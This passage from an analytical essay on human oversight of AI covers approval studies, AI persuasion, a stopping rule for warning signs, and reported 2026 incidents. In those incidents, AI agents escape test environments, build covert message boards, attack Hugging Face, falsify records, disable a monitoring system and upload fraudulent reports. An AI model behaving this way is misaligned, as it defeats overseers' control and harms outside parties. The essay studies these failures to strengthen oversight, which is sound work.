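The larger aim is to give AI systems their own incentives to obey the law. Arbel and colleagues argue that almost any goal requires resources, above all computing power, without which an AI cannot run. An A-corp that injured somebody would have to pay damages out of those resources, so even a manager that cared nothing about the law would have a reason to obey it and to check that the systems working under it did too.

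A-corps might also help with the problem of the ten managers. If an AI had to hold its assets and permissions through one registered entity, a board or regulator could look up the total before adding to it, which no manager in the hospital group could do.

The case against A-corps is that they would let a misaligned system legally obtain the property and computing power it would need to gain power. Arbel and colleagues themselves warn that a misaligned manager with broad permissions could take an A-corp's resources or spend them on its own projects. They expect badly organised A-corps to lose money and die out, leaving those whose managers pursue a coherent set of goals. But this competition rewards coherence and holding on to resources, whether or not people would approve of the A-corp's goals, so a misaligned A-corp that was patient, solvent and law-abiding would do very well.

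Damages deter an A-corp only if it expects to lose more in court than it would gain. That is probably true of fraud or pollution, but it isn't true of a takeover that would leave the courts unable to enforce anything. Human ownership gives some protection if the owners could actually dismiss the manager and find something else to do its work, but otherwise their authority is mostly formal.

Small payments to AI systems are easier to defend than open-ended ownership. A million dollars does not buy decisive power, and proof that a widely used model is misaligned could be worth far more. Letting AI systems own computing power without limit is much riskier, and counting each A-corp's assets separately would understate the risk. A thousand A-corps with $10 million each would look unremarkable in a register, but if copies of one model managed them all, systems with the same aims would control $10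 billion.

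## How well people judge what they approve

When an AI runs a purchasing department or a whole company, the usual protection is a person who can refuse its requests. This works only if the person examines each request well enough to notice when to refuse. Researchers have tested how well people do this with robots and self-driving cars, and more recently with chatbots and AI agents. In most of these experiments, the machine failed or the researchers made it give a wrong answer. None involved a misaligned AI trying to gain authority, but they give some idea of how often people catch something they should refuse.

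### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when there are signs it is wrong. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested it in 2016 in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot guided each participant to a room, navigating badly for half of them. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. Participants could leave the way they had come in or follow the robot. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier.

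The sample was small, and the participants may have guessed that they were in no danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, such as politeness or a belief that the experiment required people to follow the robot. The only way they found to discourage people from following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

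Drivers have a stronger reason to pay attention, because they could be hurt. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable self-driving Volvo. After 30 uneventful minutes, the car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the drivers' responsibilities, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. In a separate analysis of the drivers' reactions, only those who trusted the system highly had crashed.

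These drivers were watching, but they expected the car to deal with the problem. An approval system can have the same weakness, because it can confirm that a manager opened and signed a document but not that she seriously considered refusing. But a driver has only seconds to react, so the 28% figure is weak evidence about a board that has weeks.

Attention can also fade over longer periods. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes an earlier four-week trial of a Volvo that could steer within its lane and keep its distance from other cars. Drivers using this system were more likely to be looking at and handling something else later in the trial than they were earlier in the trial or when driving manually. If a misaligned AI were patient, its overseers might get used to its good performance over years.

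### Cognitive surrender

Chatbots raise a slightly different problem because people can adopt a chatbot's answers as their own. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives the AI part of the work but keeps control of the judgement, as they would when using a calculator.

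Shaw and Nave ran three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, in which each person answered seven puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

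| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The gap between the last two rows has an effect size (Cohen's *h*) of 0.81, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. People consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

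It was reasonable for people to use the chatbot. Averaging the two chatbot rows, they got about 51% of the puzzles right, which is better than they did alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have got about 69% right. Relying on a good adviser usually helps, so people have little reason to look for the rare cases when it doesn't. A misaligned AI that gave excellent advice until bad advice served its goals would benefit from this habit.

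The third experiment tested a remedy on 450 people. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong. But they still accepted most of the wrong advice. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 45.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle without it.

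Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and the feedback together, so they can't say which helped. It would be harder to give overseers feedback than payments. A manager doesn't learn seconds after approving something whether she should have refused, and with a patient AI she might find out only when it was too late to do anything about it.

The puzzles also made it easier for the chatbot to mislead people, because many would have reached its wrong answer on their own. Participants worked alone, and their answers had no consequences outside the experiment. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were generally less likely to.

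*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people become less willing to admit they don't know something after receiving AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. For an overseer, admitting this would mean sending a proposal back because the evidence is too thin. The results suggest that high stakes can help people keep their own judgement. But the AI in this study was almost always wrong, and nobody has yet tested whether an AI that is usually right has the same effect.

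### Approving an agent's actions

If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users doesn't by itself show that they were careless.

To find out what reviewers catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

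An auditor who sees in a log that a person approved a command learns little about whether the command was safe. Suppose a reviewer approves 97% of safe commands and, like these testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, her approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89, a reduction of only 11%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, or less carefully when they have a deadline. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Its data from real use were consistent with this result. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison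 was not randomised, so people who chose manual approval may have been doing different kinds of work.

The same users were far more willing to reject Claude's plans than its commands. One plausible reason is that users can judge a plan by what they want, which they know best, but to judge a command they have to work out what it will do. If this is right, overseers will be better at noticing that a proposal doesn't suit them than at noticing a hidden danger in one that does. A misaligned AI seeking authority would presumably make proposals that suited its overseers very well.

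### Handing over personal judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead a user to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgement in place of their own, or let the AI make decisions that depend on the user's values. Claude models rated the severity of each on a four-level scale, and over 95% of the main model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

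Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be about 76,000 cases a day if there were 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In some of the worst cases, users asked what to say to a partner, sent the AI's words unchanged, and came back to ask for the next message.

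These figures measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice. But Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and it need not be, as when a patient defers to a good doctor.

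The low rate for software does not show that programmers check Claude's work, because the first stage of the analysis filtered out purely technical conversations and the study was about personal judgement rather than code review. It therefore provides little evidence about the settings where AI agents have the most authority.

Its most relevant finding for overseers is that, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who leave ratings may not be typical, but satisfaction is a poor test of whether someone has kept control. An organisation that asked its managers how they liked working with an AI could get very positive answers from those who had stopped thinking for themselves.

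### An adviser that argues better than experts

Overseers often ask for advice before they decide, and AI systems have become very persuasive advisers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which the AI or a human tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a typed conversation, and rated it again. The table shows how far different persuaders moved opinion compared with a chat about something else, and how much further the AI moved it.

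| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

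In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. An earlier version of the paper, from June 2026, gave the ratio as nearly three.

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. Across all the persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners mostly could not tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

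It is uncertain how far these results apply to a minister or a company board. The people in the experiments were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes about policies they had no power over. Overseers usually know more about the subject, but knowledge helped only a little in the experiments. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Overseers can also take time to decide. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

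But officials who consult the same AI every day give it many chances to renew a persuasive effect that fades. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. They also warn that an AI that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than people the audience already trusts. That would help a longtime human adviser until the AI has had time to earn the same trust. Overseers may also depend on the AI for the facts, whereas anyone can look up arguments about British policy.

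The researchers instructed these models to persuade, so the experiments are evidence of ability, not of a wish to manipulate. The results make it more plausible that an AI could become better at politics than the best human lobbyists, as Agent-5 does in the *AI 2027* scenario. Current models already outperform some professional persuaders, although persuading strangers in a typed chat is a much narrower skill than lobbying.

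### Reasons to expect better from overseers

People don't always trust machines. In 2015, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often stop using it. But other research has found that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's on structured tasks, as Shaw and Nave note. In their second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and its wrong answers did them no measurable harm.

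Algorithm aversion would help protect overseers against a careless misaligned system, but much less against a patient one. It could even benefit a patient system if overseers abandon an honest AI that reports its errors in favour of one that seems to make none.

Experts can also find faults when that is their job. Apollo Research spent two weeks trying to get dangerous actions past Claude Code's automated check by inserting them into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret for the final test, so Anthropic could not simply fix the examples it had seen. Apollo's researchers were looking for failures and didn't need any of the commands to go through, whereas a programmer clicking "approve" is usually trying to finish something else.

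But expertise can decline if people stop using it. Shaw and Nave cite research suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopies can become worse at diagnosis without it. Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They train pilots in how automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand now and then, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. An individual pilot might not fly by hand without that encouragement.

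Organisations can also be more careful than individuals by separating the person who wants a project from the person who approves it, and by making everyone wait. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. That rule puts a more knowledgeable person in charge, but we can't infer from it how many faults the senior engineers catch.

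A board that studied one proposal for a month would probably do much better than the testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested a board or any group of experts deciding together whether to give an AI more authority.

### What makes an approval weak

Approval is a weaker check when people have little time. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. When the chatbot was wrong, the share of correct answers among its regular users fell from 20% without the time limit to 12% with it. Part of that drop came from people who ran out of time, which Shaw and Nave counted as a wrong answer. In war, AI can cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or even seconds, according to The Straits Times. An officer may then have the formal right to refuse an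 attack but no time to find a reason to.

People miss more when they have many requests to review, even if nobody is in a hurry. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At ten minutes per order, the hospital purchasing manager who lets an AI draft her orders would need a little over three hours to review 20 of them. Reviewing 200 with the same care would take more than 33 hours, so she would have to skim most of them or give up the productivity that justified the system.

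Dependence on an AI makes it harder to refuse what it proposes. If the AI's order is the only way to get gloves to the wards by Friday, the manager will probably sign even if something about it bothers her. Dependence can also lead to more dependence. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students said they had stopped evaluating what an AI produced. When they got stuck, some asked it for still more help instead of repairing their own understanding. They felt ashamed and frustrated, but the researchers think these feelings gave them less reason to break the habit. The study relies on the students' own accounts, so it can't show how common this is or whether experienced engineers do the same.

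The effect of shared responsibility is harder to judge, because extra reviewers should help but each may check less carefully. If five people each had an independent 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous request, there would be a 52% chance that at least one caught it. If each assumed that the others were checking and became half as likely to catch it, that chance would fall to 30%. If all five read the same misleading summary, it could be barely higher than for one person. A single reviewer who had the original evidence and a 60% chance of spotting the problem would be more likely to catch it than any of these groups.

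Organisations may also keep a human reviewer mainly to have someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The reviewer has a strong personal reason to refuse dangerous requests but may lack the time or information to recognise them. The executives who decide how many requests she handles may never have to answer for the result.

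A single, obvious decision to put an AI in charge of an army would avoid some of these problems, because it would be rare and attract attention, and officials could take months over it. The many small approvals that usually come first don't get that attention. By the time officials consider the large decision, most of their information may come from systems that people approved in those smaller steps.

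## How warning signs get explained away

Overseers who have given an AI too much authority can still revoke it if they act when something looks wrong. But warning signs are almost never conclusive, as the committee in *AI 2027* finds with Agent-4, so overseers need to decide how much evidence is enough to act on.

### When to stop

Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerously misaligned, *L* the loss if it is and nobody stops it, and *C* the cost of stopping it. If stopping would prevent the loss, overseers should stop when

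*p* × *L* > *C*

Overseers should stop a system when *p*, the probability that it is dangerous, is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the loss from stopping it and *L* is the loss from letting a dangerous system continue. If *L* is five times *C*, the threshold is 20%. At that point the system is still four times as likely to be safe as dangerous, so overseers who wait for proof of danger wait much too long.

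Suppose overseers initially think there is a 5% chance that a system is dangerously misaligned, or odds of 1 to 19. They then see three independent warning signs, each four times as likely if the system is misaligned as if it is not. Each sign should multiply the odds by four.

| Warnings so far | Probability if overseers add them up | Probability if they start from 5% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
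| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 46% | 17% |
| 3 | 77% | 17% |

Overseers who keep a running total stop at the second warning, while those who go back to 5% each time never stop, and each of their decisions looks reasonable on its own. An organisation can easily make this mistake without anyone being careless. One team looks into a warning, finds a plausible harmless cause and closes the case. The next warning goes to a different team, which starts from the company's general view that the system is probably fine.

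However, real warnings often aren't independent, which can make them much weaker evidence when combined. Suppose each warning appears 80% of the time with a misaligned system and 20% of the time with an aligned one, the same 4-to-1 ratio as before. Suppose also that those figures include a 10% chance that the test environment is broken in a way that sets off all three warnings, whether or not the system is misaligned. Seeing all three then raises the probability of misalignment to only about 21%, instead of the 77% for independent warnings.

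Engineers could now inspect the test environment. If they find that it is broken, the warnings provide no evidence and the probability returns to 5%. If they find that it works, the probability rises to about 95%. The inspection is much more useful than further debate about the same three warnings. Overseers who point out that the environment could be broken but don't inspect it are still left with a probability of 21%, which is above the threshold.

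The threshold also depends on whose losses the overseers count. A company pays most of the cost of stopping its own system but may bear only part of the loss if something goes wrong. If it would bear a quarter of the loss and considered only its own finances, its threshold would be 80%, and even three independent warnings would not be enough to reach it. Dependence can also raise the threshold, because an organisation that can't work without a system loses more by stopping it. But such a system can usually do more damage, so dependence alone is not a good reason to keep using it.

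### Where harmless explanations come from

An alarming result can have many causes besides a dangerous system. The test may be wrong, as when an interpretability probe gives a false alarm. Somebody may have misconfigured the environment, such as by setting an impossible task or leaving a network connection open. The system may be playing a role. Language models learn from a lot of fiction, and if a test resembles the start of a story about a rebellious machine, they may continue it. The system may also be reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as looking up the answers.

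These explanations are all common, and it is sensible to consider them because they affect the likelihood ratio. If an aligned system would produce a certain alarming transcript 60% of the time and a misaligned one 80% of the time, the transcript should raise a 5% suspicion of misalignment to only 6.6%.

Finding the cause of a warning sign doesn't show that the behavior is harmless. A misconfiguration may explain how a system was able to misbehave but not why it did. Reward hacking is itself a form of misalignment, because the system is pursuing a score instead of the result its developers wanted. It may be mild and involve no plan to gain power, but overseers need separate evidence for that.

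A fix can also make a warning look less serious than it was. Suppose a developer discovers that a system has been copying answers from a website, and blocks the website. The copying stops, so the developer considers the problem solved. But the system may still cheat whenever it finds another way, and the developer has lost the sign that would have revealed this tendency.

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

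In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI later published a detailed account of the warnings its staff had seen and what they did about them, which makes the case relevant here even though nobody had consented to the attack.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behaviour to early May, when agents in training received tasks that required files they couldn't access. Some tried to get onto the internet. Others left notes for each other in a shared store of software packages, which gradually became an unauthorised message board.

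| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to | Testing and training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and responders found that they were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
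| 5 July | After the store crashed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took it offline and closed the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests | |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face discovered the attack and disclosed it on 16 July |
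| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to connect its own agents to the attack | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI does not explain why its on-call staff let the June test continue. California sued the company in November, and according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI mistook the activity for part of a capability test. That would have been an easy mistake, because the test was meant to measure how well the agents could hack. But the test did not require the agents to probe OpenAI's own network or communicate with each other, as they were doing.

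The decision also looks poor under the stopping rule. Halting one test run would probably have wasted some computing time and delayed OpenAI by a few days. If a breach would have been 50 times as bad as that, a 2% chance of one would have been enough to justify stopping. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that was mainly responsible, which was presumably far more disruptive than halting one run would have been.

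The company as a whole had more evidence than the people making each decision. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders saw it in June. But OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that the board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. These leaders had some of the same disadvantages as overseers who go back to 5% with every warning.

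These warnings all came from agents misusing the same shared store, so they weren't independent. But that misuse was the actual problem, not the result of a broken test that made harmless agents look dangerous. If the leaders had known about the connection, they would have had more reason to act.

OpenAI's repairs in early July removed the agents' existing routes to the internet, but not their tendency to look for new ones. While the first message board was available, OpenAI had trained the agents that later set up the second one. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

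OpenAI writes that, "with the benefit of hindsight," some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Important signals are easier to tell from the rest afterwards. But people investigated the June alert and made a decision about it, so the problem was not simply that nobody had noticed.

### What OpenAI's explanation leaves open

OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking under unusual conditions. Some tasks appear to have been impossible, the agents kept working on them for a very long time, and other agents sent them messages encouraging them to misbehave.

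Good evidence supports the first part of this explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as each of the others. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they were given the instructions and software that customers use.

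This suggests that ordinary users face much less risk than the attack alone would imply, but the behaviour may still have had a deeper cause. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had become more likely to probe and exploit their environment during one of the training runs that produced the main research model. In some cases, training had rewarded them for it. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to use this habit, but agents would also encounter such tasks in real work.

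Outside researchers also investigated the agents' behaviour, over six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they took part anyway, which is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding of the instructions.

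Wijk and colleagues also disagree with OpenAI about what the agents wanted. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents already believed their tasks were impossible. At least 20% of the agents in the sample expressed clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some successful small-scale falsification. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records, but the difference matters to anyone who uses such records to judge whether an agent is safe.

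Neither investigation found a plan to gain lasting power. Wijk and colleagues observed that when agents wrote about changing their transcripts, they were always trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents were also very open about this in their reasoning, which a patient misaligned system would presumably avoid. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

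In their outside inquiry, Wijk and colleagues say little about how OpenAI's staff interpreted the early warnings. They concentrated on 7–13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

### Pauses, restarts and late discoveries

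OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

On 20 September, another agent got around its restrictions during training. Five days later, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when confident that additional safeguards were in place. According to Infobae, California alleges that the pause lasted just five days and that work had resumed by 1 October.

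A short pause can be long enough if developers know what needs fixing. But according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), on 6 October a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. This suggests that OpenAI had not dealt with whatever makes its models willing to deceive a scorer or falsify a result. It doesn't show that the new network controls failed, because uploading false reports is a different kind of misbehaviour from escaping onto the internet.

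OpenAI has also acted on a warning, even though this meant giving up a major product launch, at least for now. In late September, Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a report that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such evidence falls well short of proving that a model is dangerous. The decision suggests that companies do not always explain warnings away, although it came after months of public incidents, when another would have been very damaging.

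Overseers can't add up warnings they don't know about. By mid-October, OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents, most from May or June, that it did not discover or disclose until months later. In one June incident, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Forlini reports that the agent questioned several times whether this was ethical before going ahead. In another, an agent made an unauthorised payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, which OpenAI did not discover until September. If staff had known about both cases when they restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, they would have had more evidence that the trouble was not confined to one shared software store.

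Later disclosures have added to the count. In October, Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that agents had switched off one of the safeguards meant to monitor them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to Infobae, OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public, or about a third. No court has yet tested the state's claims.

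Eighty incidents may be a very small share of the millions of training and test records that OpenAI reviewed. A low rate is reassuring for predicting how an agent will behave on a typical task. It is less reassuring for deciding whether to give a system control of something important, because one incident could be enough to cause serious harm.

Other companies have had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The company attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests. It later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside hacking evaluations. Meta has also said that its AI hacked into places it shouldn't have (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*,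 2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the lawsuit, but it makes the risk look worse. A mistake by one company would be a good explanation if only its agents had escaped, but similar reports from several companies make a common cause more likely. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

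### Why warnings lose their audience

In Bostrom's scenario of a treacherous turn, some people in the early years treat each accident as a sign of worse to come, but the disasters they predict never happen. By the time researchers are testing the AI that will eventually turn on them, large industries depend on continued progress and the researchers are excited about their work. Anyone who still objects is easy to dismiss because earlier warnings have repeatedly been wrong.

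The absence of a disaster is evidence against a warning only if the disaster would probably have happened by then. It is therefore reasonable to trust people less if they predict a crash every year and no crash comes. But if the warning was that a system would behave well until it had enough power, both those who believe the warning and those who doubt it should expect years of good behaviour. Overseers who treat the warnings as false alarms because of those years will be least willing to listen when the system is about to gain decisive authority.

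The 2026 incidents could make people take warnings more seriously, since a real attack is harder to dismiss than a prediction. But people could also get used to such incidents. Hugging Face contained the attack, and most people noticed no effect. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. A more capable misaligned agent might leave fewer obvious traces, so a year without incidents could mean that developers had solved the problem or that they could no longer detect it.

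Employees who take the danger seriously, like the few suspicious ones Kokotajlo imagines, may not be able to persuade the rest of their company. Suppose nine members of a committee think there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerously misaligned, and the tenth, who has studied it most closely, thinks the chance is 50%. Their average estimate is 14%, below the 20% threshold. If the tenth member has seen evidence that the others haven't, they should move towards her estimate, but the committee can vote or average its estimates without anyone doing so.

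Warnings can also reach the top of a company without leading to enough change. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reports that five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had raised concerns about its security over several years, and that some had reached executives and the board. These concerns were mostly about who could see confidential information and how carefully the company checked its internal tools, not about misaligned AI. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. One source said that in August, after the attack, the company moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work.

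### When the sceptics are right

Some alarming claims about AI deserve to be dismissed. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Some people thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she may just have been pointing out water and a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of his signs were prompted by his teachers or copied from them.

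Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of AI scheming often rely on striking anecdotes, don't always include control conditions, and describe a model's behaviour with words such as "wants" or "pretends" that assume what the researchers are trying to prove. The studies may also lack a clear theory of what scheming is and what would count as evidence against it. Summerfield and colleagues think the evidence should meet a higher standard, though they do not claim that AI systems could never scheme.

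Suppose researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at any cost, let it discover that its developers plan to replace it, and find that it tries to prevent this. To learn whether the model has a lasting aim of its own, they would need control conditions that remove the instruction or make the scenario less obviously a story. If the behaviour then disappears, the model was probably following its instructions or playing a role. The result still matters because users may give a deployed model similar instructions, but it isn't good evidence of a hidden plan.

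The Hugging Face attack is much stronger evidence than a single strange transcript because hundreds of agents took part, they damaged a real company's security, and outside researchers could examine over a thousand complete transcripts. The attack supports the claim that these agents pursued aims their developers did not intend, but Summerfield's standard would rule out the claim that they were waiting until they could take over.

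Sceptics are also right to worry about false alarms. In the example, the probability of dangerous misalignment is 17% after a first warning, so if overseers always stopped at that point, about five in six stops would be unnecessary. Stopping useful medical research or a hospital's purchasing system does harm, and staff may start ignoring an alarm that is nearly always false. Under the stopping rule, overseers should carry on when the evidence is weak enough, provided they remember it when the next warning arrives.

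### Testing a harmless explanation

The best way to tell a sound explanation from a convenient one is to ask what it predicts before anyone knows the result. If impossible tasks caused the agents to misbehave, the misbehaviour should stop when developers remove those tasks and return when developers put them back. If the cause was role play, changing the story should change the behaviour. An overseer who blames a test error should be able to say what a corrected test will show. Someone who already knows the result can usually find a harmless explanation that fits it, so the fit alone deserves little confidence.

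It also helps if people who don't benefit from the explanation check it. Wijk and colleagues' different account of the agents' motives gives other investigators something to test, even though independent researchers may have less information than a developer and can be wrong when they disagree with it. METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data.

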